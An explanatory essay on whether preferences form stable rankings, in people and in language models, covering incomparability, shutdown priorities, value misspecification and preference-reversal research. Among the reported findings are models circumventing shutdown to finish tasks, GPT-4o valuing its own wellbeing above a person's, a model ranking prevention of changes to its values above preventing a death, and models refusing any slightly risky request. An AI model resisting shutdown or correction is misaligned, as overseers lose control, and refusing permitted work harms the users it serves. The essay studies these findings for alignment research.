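Forced choices can also provide evidence of gaps if Alice makes them repeatedly. Suppose she picks law over music 69% of the time when the legal job pays 81,000 and 31% of the time when it pays 80,000. A single utility function with equally noisy comparisons could explain this, but it would also predict that she picks the 81,000 legal job over the 80,000 one only 84% of the time. If she picks it every time, the noise must come from comparing law with music. A designer who wants to detect gaps should therefore include many comparisons between similar options, even though the answers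 may seem obvious.

Neither test can rule out that Alice has a complete ranking but is bad at comparing very different careers. Her threshold might be large for law and music but small for two legal jobs, and then her answers would look the same as those of someone with a gap. She could try each career for a few months. If she then ranked them confidently, her earlier answers were probably due to ignorance, but if she still answered "neither", a gap would become more likely.

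### Priorities above the weights

Some instructions seem too important to be weighed against other goals. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models worked through several tasks after being warned that they would be shut down before finishing. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, sometimes circumvented the shutdown to complete the tasks.

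Suppose a robot maximises utility, and obeying a shutdown command adds 100 to its utility while each completed task adds 30. The robot obeys if evading would let it finish only one more task, but evades if it could finish four more, because they would be worth 120. Enough tasks will outweigh any finite bonus for obeying. An infinite bonus would also fail, because infinity plus 10 is the same as infinity plus 30, so the robot could no longer tell a good job from a bad one while it obeyed.

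Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a *lexicographic utility*, a list of numbers like the one for the candy bars. The first number records whether the robot obeys, and the second how well it does its tasks:

- obey and complete no more tasks: (1, 0)
- evade and complete four more: (0, 120)

The first option is better, no matter how many tasks the robot could complete by evading. When two options are equally obedient, the robot chooses the one with the higher second number, so it remains useful.

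The first number has to depend on what the person has said. A robot that always preferred to be off would try to get itself shut down, and one that always preferred to be on would resist. Benavoli and colleagues warn that a robot might not learn this dependence from examples. If the examples omit whether the person had given the command to switch off, the robot learns whichever preference is more common in them. They recommend building in the priority and having the robot learn only how good each way of doing the task is.

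They suggest arranging other instructions for language models in the same way. Demands such as "comply with shutdown" and "do not kill" would be at the top, followed by the *system prompt* (the standing instructions that developers give a model) and then the user's requests. Developers already intend the system prompt to take precedence over what users write, but writing down a priority doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, most of the models were *more* likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

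A list of priorities also can't settle a conflict between principles on the same level. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) discusses Constitutional AI, which gives a model written principles to follow, and points out that an instruction to be helpful and harmless states the conflict between the two without resolving it. Ranking harmlessness first would settle it, but the model could then refuse any request that carried the slightest risk.

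Benavoli and colleagues see this problem in the rule against killing. Driving always carries some chance of a fatal accident, so a robot that followed the rule strictly could never drive to fetch coffee. They think shutdown is easier because the command is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over when an autopilot switches off.

But in their model the robot chooses whether to obey, with no uncertainty about whether it will succeed. A real robot might be able to raise its chance of shutting down correctly from 99.9999% to 99.99999% by checking its wiring again. If correct shutdown had lexical priority, the robot would check the wiring before doing anything useful, and then look for something else to check. A designer could treat any chance above 99.99% as good enough. But if the robot took an independent risk of 0.01% in each of 1,000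 tasks, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10%. The designer would have to limit the total risk, and the robot would have to keep track of how much it had used.

### Values left out or slightly wrong

So far the designer has had a complete list of values, but Zhang and colleagues gave their household robot an incomplete one. They began with ten kinds of value from Schwartz's psychological theory and dropped three that they considered irrelevant to an agent living alone in a house: power, tradition and universalism, which includes concern for everyone's welfare. That seems reasonable in the simulation, but concern for other people would matter in a home with guests, or with neighbours who could hear the vacuum cleaner at night.

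*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models the harm such errors could cause. Researchers test whether an agent's values are close enough to human values, then let it optimise the world with ever greater power. The paper calls the agent's values *catastrophic* if, as its power grows, the expected value of the world by human standards falls to the lowest possible level.

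One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which the agent can set in four ways:

| Result | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is right about three of the four results, but a powerful optimiser will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, a test that allows the agent to be wrong about even one state can't exclude catastrophic values. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and the test would have to check every one. If people consider some states perfect, the test can allow a few more errors, because an agent with catastrophic values would have to be wrong about all of those states as well.

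When states vary continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough. Suppose a test allows the agent's values to differ noticeably from human values in only a tiny fraction of states. The agent could still place a very high value on the worst possible state and those close to it, and a powerful enough optimiser would find them.

To study missing values, Cross and colleagues build on a 2020 paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which treats human value as a combination of attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found conditions under which leaving out a single attribute always leads to catastrophe. For example, an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and maximizes only the number of meals would spend nothing on making them taste good. Omissions do the most damage when the omitted attributes compete for resources with the included ones.

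Cross and colleagues show that including every attribute isn't enough if the agent trades them off at the wrong rates. Suppose the restaurant agent cares about the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. It will choose a point on the *Pareto frontier*, where it can't increase one without reducing the other. But the frontier may include a point with a huge number of meals and no satisfaction. They prove that some agent that wants more of every attribute will reduce human value to a given level or below if and only if the frontier includes a point that people value at or below that level.

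The theorem also suggests a way to limit the damage. If people find every point on the frontier acceptable, an agent with the wrong trade-offs can't do much harm. In the holiday example, an assistant with linear weights picks a holiday worth about 3.16 to Alice instead of 4, which is worse but not catastrophic. The worst possible outcome can occur only if the set of possible outcomes has a shape that Cross and colleagues admit is not very natural.

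All these theorems about imperfect tests show that catastrophic values could pass, but not that training is likely to produce them. The narrow spike is a strange thing for an agent to learn by accident. Cross and colleagues say that estimating the probability would require knowing which values training tends to produce. The results do support their warning against extreme optimisation, because even a rare error matters if the agent searches until it finds that error.

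Jessica Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*, picks at random from the top-rated fraction of its options instead of taking the highest-rated one. Suppose an agent can choose among a million switch settings and wrongly rates the only one that causes a crash as the best. A quantilizer that picked from the top 1% would cause the crash about one time in 10,000, while a maximiser would cause it every time. However, a quantilizer usually misses the best option even when its values are right.

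### Does the conflict come back when the system acts?

Spizzirri thinks these methods only postpone the problem of conflicting values. He relies on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, and infers that no utility function can represent human values completely. He agrees that a system could represent several values without ranking every pair of options, and calls this a real improvement. But the system still has to choose one option from the Pareto frontier. He considers three ways of doing so:

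- It can use a hidden weighting, which brings back the common measure.
- It can choose arbitrarily, and then it can no longer claim to follow human values.
- It can ask a person each time, which is impractical and only gives it more facts about what people choose, when it needs to know what they *ought* to choose.

As he puts it, "Multi-objective methods defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it."

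This argument doesn't account for Chang's distinction between having no common measure and having no ranking. Berlin's view about measurement therefore doesn't prove that there are gaps, though gaps may exist for other reasons.

People also have to act where there is a gap. If Alice picks music, we could describe her choice with a weighting that favours music, but she may not believe in that weighting or follow it next time. A machine could likewise pick an unranked option without recording it as better. If neither option is better, an arbitrary choice doesn't go against anybody's values. The machine would also have to keep a record of the options it had passed up, so that a series of such choices didn't lead to something worse.

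Asking a person is more defensible than Spizzirri allows. When Alice chooses between law and music, the assistant can respect her decision because it is hers to make. It doesn't need to infer from her answer which career is objectively better. It also needs to ask only about gaps that matter, not about every action.

This reply works less well when one system makes choices for many people. Spizzirri gives the example of a content moderation system that has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. If Alice arbitrarily favours free expression on her own website, she affects few people, but a system that makes the same arbitrary choice in millions of cases imposes it on everyone. Designers could let communities choose their own rules, though somebody would still have to decide which conflicts each community may settle for itself.

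Spizzirri mainly objects to specifications that no longer change. He argues that a system can alter the world so much that its original values no longer fit. For example, developers might train an AI system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. If it later learns to give clear explanations that don't match how it actually reached its answers, "transparent" could mean either clear or faithful, and the developers didn't specify which in the original training. In Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' terms, the grounding function would be out of date even if the weights were still right. They accept that fixed datasets can't keep up with changing values, and propose that future systems keep asking people for new comparisons.

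## Do choices reveal a stable ranking of values, in people and in language models?

Asking people to make new comparisons helps a machine learn their values only if their answers reflect values they already have, or would at least stand by. Researchers who train AI systems on human preferences usually assume that they do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences in place of values, and 87% use utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly.

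Smart and colleagues started from four heavily cited papers and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count and kept the 94 in which values were a central topic. All four starting papers are about training systems on human preferences, so papers that cite them were likely to rely on preferences too. The percentages therefore describe one influential tradition better than they describe work on machine values as a whole.

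Two annotators read each paper, and they often disagreed. They agreed on whether a paper treats value as one thing or many only 54% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa was also 0.22 for whether a paper defines value at all, although they agreed 75% of the time. They agreed more on whether a paper treats values as preferences or as principles (86%, with a kappa of 0.47). Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%.

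They also argue that anyone who adopts preference optimisation must believe that values are individual, static and monist. Monism doesn't follow, since a pluralist can also use a single total, as the consultant choosing an office did.

### Choices that go round in a circle

The best-known evidence against a stable ranking comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who published *Intransitivity of Preferences* in 1969. He asked students to choose between pairs of these gambles:

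| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed each gamble's chance of winning as a black sector on a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. A student who ignored these small differences would choose the larger prize each time, taking a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But the difference in chance between a and e is easy to see, and a student who cared about it would choose e over a, making the preferences circular.

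Tversky first screened 18 students and kept the eight whose choices looked circular. Each of the eight then compared every pair 20 times, and most of them made circular choices. None of them had noticed, and some refused to believe it. Because he selected these students, his experiment can't show how common circular preferences are.

Tversky's experiment may not show that the eight students had intransitive preferences. People who compare the same two gambles 20 times rarely give the same answer every time, so Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble she chose more often. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected his statistical test in *Statistical Issues in Measurement* (1985) and found a significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight.

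Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised a deeper problem in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Suppose Ben's ranking of three gambles changes from day to day, and each of these is his ranking on a third of days:

- x, then y, then z
- y, then z, then x
- z, then x, then y

He chooses x over y on two days out of three, y over z on two out of three, and z over x on two out of three. His majority choices form a circle, although his ranking is transitive every day. If someone always answers from some transitive ranking, however much it varies, then

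$$P(x \text{ over } y) + P(y \text{ over } z) + P(z \text{ over } x) \le 2$$

because no ranking can agree with all three choices at once. Regenwetter and his colleagues ran a new version of the experiment with 18 people and found that nearly everyone's choices met conditions of this kind.

This defends transitivity by giving up stability. A learning model with one fixed utility function and random errors would misrepresent Ben, who has three rankings and makes no errors. The experiments also don't show why a ranking might vary. Ben could be changing his mind, or he could be filling gaps in his ranking differently each day, as Alice did when she was forced to choose between law and music.

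### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people can rank the same two bets differently depending on how someone asks. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they paired bets that were likely to win a little with bets that had a small chance of winning a lot. A typical pair from later experiments is:

- a 35/36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1
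- an 11/36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50

The two bets have almost equal expected winnings, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they chose the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who set a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust enough for the chance of losing, while people who choose pay more attention to the chance of winning.

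They later found the same reversals among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the effect disappear by letting people play for real money, but it persisted.

Suppose Ann says that the safer bet is worth $3.50 to her and the long shot $5, but chooses the safer bet. Her preferences then seem circular, with the safer bet above the long shot, the long shot above $4, and $4 above the safer bet. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by also offering people a choice between each bet and a sum of money that fell between the prices they had given the two bets. Only about a tenth of the reversals were circular. In roughly two thirds, people had overpriced the long shot, for example by saying it was worth $5 and then choosing $4 over it.

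A person may choose consistently between bets and still rank them differently when pricing them. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, rather than recalling one they already had. A system that learns only from pairwise choices would never detect the conflict, because its data would contain only one of the two rankings.

But the bets in each pair were nearly equal in expected value, and most people had no earlier opinion about them. It would be surprising if Alice chose a healthy dinner over spoiled fish but put a higher price on the fish. The reversals also fit the idea that people have stable concerns, such as winning often and winning a lot, and weigh them differently in different tasks.

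### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz looked for structure in what people say they value rather than in what they choose. In *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992), people rated 56 items, such as equality, social power and an exciting life, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance).

He then mapped the items, placing two close together if people who rated one highly also tended to rate the other highly. The items fell into ten regions around a circle, one for each of the ten kinds of value that the designers of the household robot started from. Power lies next to achievement, and both lie opposite universalism and benevolence, which concern other people's welfare. Self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition.

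Schwartz's first data came from 20 countries, and his 2012 overview of the theory drew on samples from 82. Most samples produced roughly the same circle, though neighbouring values sometimes overlapped or changed places. In 2001, he and Anat Bardi found that people in most countries gave benevolence, universalism and self-direction the highest average importance, and power one of the lowest.

This is good evidence that some values are harder to combine than others, and that people in very different societies find the same combinations hard. It doesn't show how any individual trades one value for another. Ann and Bea could both rate benevolence 6 and achievement 5, but Ann might turn down a promotion to look after her father when Bea wouldn't. The map also can't show whether either woman's ranking has gaps, since nobody asked them to compare options.

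Schwartz's theory is pluralist in Schroeder's terms, because ranking achievement below benevolence doesn't make achievement any less basic. Smart and colleagues describe the theory as ultimately monistic, because it resolves conflicts between values through a hierarchy of importance. They make a stronger point when they cite anthropologists and others who find that what people value depends on their situation more than a fixed list would suggest. Even if people everywhere rate "equality" as important, they may mean different things by it.

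### The case against treating preferences as values

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the name *preferentism* to a group of four assumptions:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility.
- An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences.
- It is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences.

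They reject all four, and their argument against the first is the most relevant here. A preference only orders two options, whether it is a disposition to choose one of them, a liking for it, or a considered judgement that it is better. It leaves out the person's reasons, which a learner needs to predict her preferences among new options, as de Font-Reaulx also argued.

Philosophers call a concept *thin* if it only evaluates, as "better" does, and *thick* if it also describes, as "healthy" and "funny" do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people decide by applying thick concepts, and that a machine can't treat these as simple features of an option. We can't judge whether an action was helpful, for example, without working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with what people in the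 field already knew.

They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, which they call *evaluate, commensurate, decide*. Alice might first judge law and music separately by income, creativity and the company she would keep. She would then weigh these judgements against each other as far as she could, which might leave the two careers unranked. Finally, she would choose. On this model, the difference between choosing and pricing bets could arise in the second stage, because the task changes how people combine their judgements while the judgements themselves stay the same.

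Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl and by Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti as evidence that people leave some options unranked, and conclude that a utility function can represent human preferences only approximately.

The three-stage model is more realistic than a single utility function but harder to learn. If Alice chooses law, she may have judged it more creative than an observer would expect, given income unusual weight, or made a mistake at the final stage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not be enough to recover her concepts. They propose using language models to supply the ordinary meanings of words such as "helpful", and combining these meanings with a structured model of how people think.

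To interpret people's mistakes, they recommend assuming *resource rationality*, which means that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. If Alice buys the first healthy meal she sees, she may be avoiding the effort of comparing every dish in the shop. They think this assumption may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since it counts against the theory that she wants the opposite of everything she chooses and always fails to get it. That seems right, but only because resource rationality is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said a learner would need. A learner that relied on it would still misjudge what people want when they waste their time.

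Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also change an assistant's goal. Because preferences change and depend on context, they think a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake should help negotiate.

### Thicker models and their difficulties

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), to which two of the same researchers contributed, proposes an alternative. The "stack" consists of institutions that depend on one another. For example, a person wants meaningful connection with friends, the recommender system measures this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each level loses some information about what the person wanted.

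Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences lose much of the information about what matters to a person from the start, because a record of someone scrolling for three hours looks the same whether she was enjoying herself or couldn't stop. Some economists and philosophers would fix this by "laundering" preferences, which means correcting for biases or leaving out choices people make under conditions such as addiction. But to decide which conditions to exclude, we already need a view about which choices reflect what matters to a person.

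They are also dissatisfied with writing values down in ordinary language. Suppose an assistant has been told to "be helpful", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help her pass, refusing might help her learn, and explaining the ideas without the answers might do some of both. The instruction doesn't settle which of these counts as helpful, so the assistant could interpret it differently each time.

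They recommend replacing both approaches with *thick models of value*, which restrict what can count as a value without fixing which values people should have. A designer might accept only criteria that people regard as part of living well, only norms that a community practises, or only values that stay useful from many points of view. The designer might also require a new value to improve on an old one. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as ways of respecting the listener, and so find it easier to decide when each matters more.

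The most developed example comes from Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, who asked people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each person about what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, such as whether a reply was kind or supportive. A preference survey would have collected votes for or against abortion, and an open question might have produced slogans. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental", so acquiring wealth would not count.

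This is an attractive way to keep means and ends apart, but Edelman and colleagues warn that people who talk to an AI system at length may simply accept what it suggests, and that nobody can then tell a person's own view from the system's. An interview by a language model carries the same risk. Researchers could test whether the interviews uncover values or help to construct them by questioning the same people in two different ways, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with bets. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

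### Preferences as evidence

A preference can be evidence of a value without being one. Alice's choice between two dinners is evidence about her concern for her health, even though that concern is not itself a preference between dinners. A defender of preference learning can therefore accept most of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say about thick concepts and still collect comparisons.

The alternatives to studying choices also depend on behaviour. People in interviews may say what sounds admirable, and a written principle may reflect the views of whoever argued most forcefully. Making a choice often means giving something up. If Ann turns down a promotion to look after her father, we learn more about how she weighs her career against his care than we would from her rating benevolence 6 out of 7.

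Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also concede two points that help this defence. They say reward functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a list of every comparison a person would make would be vast and give little guidance about new choices. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other. For example, someone who asks a satnav for a route is probably willing to trade minutes against fuel.

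Lichtenstein and Slovic discovered the reversals by comparing people's choices between bets with the prices they put on them. A learner could make similar comparisons, trusting a ranking more when choices, prices and explanations agree, and treating it as uncertain when they don't. This wouldn't help with the person who can't stop scrolling if she also pays for the app and says she loves it.

### Measuring the preferences of language models

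The same questions arise when researchers ask whether a language model has values of its own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models with 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, they described two of these states, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

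They usually ran each prompt ten times, and they presented every pair in both orders and combined the answers. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they compared only some of them, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in utility or that they had compared less often. They then gave each outcome an average utility and a variance, chosen so that

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d/s)$$

matched the answers as well as possible. Here *d* is the average utility of *x* minus that of *y*, *s*² is the sum of their two variances, and Φ is the same function as in the model of Alice's forced choices. If two averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time.

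Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisively a model chose between two options and whether it gave the same answer when the options were swapped. They measured transitivity by the probability that a model's choices among three random outcomes would form a cycle. More capable models were more decisive, and the largest models' choices formed cycles less than 1% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted more capable models' choices better, including choices that weren't used in the fitting.

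Other tests gave similar results. As models became more capable, the utility they assigned to a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of the measured values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

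Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios to test whether models value some things as means to others. Each scenario had two starting states and two final states, with a probability of getting from each starting state to each final state. Suppose working hard leads to a promotion 70% of the time and not working hard leads to one 20% of the time. If a promotion is worth 1, no promotion is worth 0, and work matters only for what it leads to, then working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. The researchers looked for the rewards at the two final states that best explained a model's utilities for all four states.

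The fit was better for more capable models. It was poor with unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, which counts against the suspicion that the method could fit any four numbers. But this doesn't show that the models value hard work *only* as a means. A model that had learned from its training text to rate hard work highly for its own sake could also produce a number near 0.7. Similarly, while Alice's circumstances stayed the same, we couldn't tell whether she liked vegetables or wanted to be healthy.

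### Does forcing a choice create the ranking?

The answer differs for completeness and transitivity. The models couldn't reply that neither outcome was better, so the completeness test measures decisiveness. A model with many gaps in its ranking could pass by choosing the same outcome each time it saw a given pair, just as forced choices hid the gap in Alice's ranking from her robot.

Forcing a model to choose doesn't by itself make its choices transitive, however. If a model tossed a fair coin for every pair, three outcomes would form a circle a quarter of the time. Gaps like Alice's would also produce some circles. When forced to choose, she picks music over the better-paid legal job 31% of the time and the worse-paid legal job over music 31% of the time, so her choices among the three careers would form a circle about 10% of the time. A rate below 1% is therefore good evidence of some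 consistent ordering, though many sets of three were probably easy, since almost any ordering puts a kayak above an asteroid.

The order of the options is a bigger problem. When GPT-4o was unsure, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it always chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Treating answers that stayed on the same letter in both orders as 50–50 also made the fitted utilities more accurate.

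This shows that GPT-4o's answers depended on the outcomes as well as the letters, but not that the model was indifferent. If $3,000 and the car were exactly equal in utility, the model should prefer $3,001 to the car, and Mazeika and colleagues changed the sum by thousands. A gap, or a difference too small for the model to detect, would fit these answers equally well. Averaging over both orders would also improve the fit if the model tended to say "A" when the choice was hard.

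*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. Fitted utilities predicted 94% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 89% for every model and topic. But a ranking that predicts answers to forced choices may not predict much else. The paper also tests the rankings in behavioural experiments and finds what its subtitle calls *A Utility-Behavior Gap in Large Language Models*.

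Smart and colleagues doubt that this coherence is surprising, since developers train the models with methods that assume utility maximisation. Mazeika and colleagues think training on similar text explains why capable models develop similar utilities. They tested chat models, which developers had already trained to respond in preferred ways, so their results can't show how much of the coherence existed before that training.

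### The same choice in a different task

Mazeika and colleagues found that their results held when they changed the wording, language, spelling and option labels. The utilities also hardly changed when they asked the question after a long software-engineering task. But none of these changes gave the model a reason to answer differently.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's choices change with the task it is given. Five models chose between two options, either with no task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They could reason briefly before answering "A" or "B". In one experiment, the models ranked 15 countries by traits such as beauty, culture and democracy. For one model, Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, compared with 3 of 30 for rewording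 the question and 8 of 150 for changing the randomness of its answers.

Those tests used only the answers that stayed the same when the two countries swapped places, about 80% of the total. So in 2026, option order still affected roughly one answer in five on questions like these.

In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues compared 50 of the kinds of outcome that Mazeika and colleagues had used, covering every pair in both orders. The results were mixed:

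| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Average correlation between the rankings for two tasks | 0.96 |
| Outcomes that changed rank significantly between at least two tasks | 60.8% |
| Largest ratio of two outcomes' utilities across tasks, divided by the smallest | 2.47 for the median pair |

The first two numbers are compatible because the outcomes were so varied. With 50 outcomes, a correlation of 0.96 still allows typical moves of about four places. Saving a life stays above receiving money, which stays above being in debt, while outcomes of similar importance change places. The most unstable categories were animals, human lives and the AI system's own survival. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to its values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It didn't do this for any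 region when it had no task or was writing a news article or a Reddit post.

This is a serious problem for claims such as the one that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Trhlik and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o. Their own ratios also need some caution, because they depend on setting the utility of "no change" to 0 and can become huge when an outcome's utility is close to 0. Sampling error alone would also produce some variation between tasks. Still, there is little reason to treat a single exchange rate as a fixed property of a model.

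Language models also have trouble with numbers when they estimate what *people* want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If a model says that Ben would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also say that he would need $10 to exchange the first for the second. The answers weren't consistent in this way, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can summarise them faithfully. This resembles the mismatch between choosing bets and pricing them. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (2025) reports that models choosing on a user's behalf are also sensitive to the order of the options, and that asking only for strict preferences doesn't represent the user reliably.

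Trhlik and colleagues leave open why the task makes a difference. A model writing a Reddit post may have different preferences, or it may be predicting what the post's author would choose. Researchers could test this by stating the author's opinions in the prompt and checking whether the differences between tasks disappear. If they did, the model would be changing its prediction about the author, and its own ranking, if it has one, might be the same in every task.
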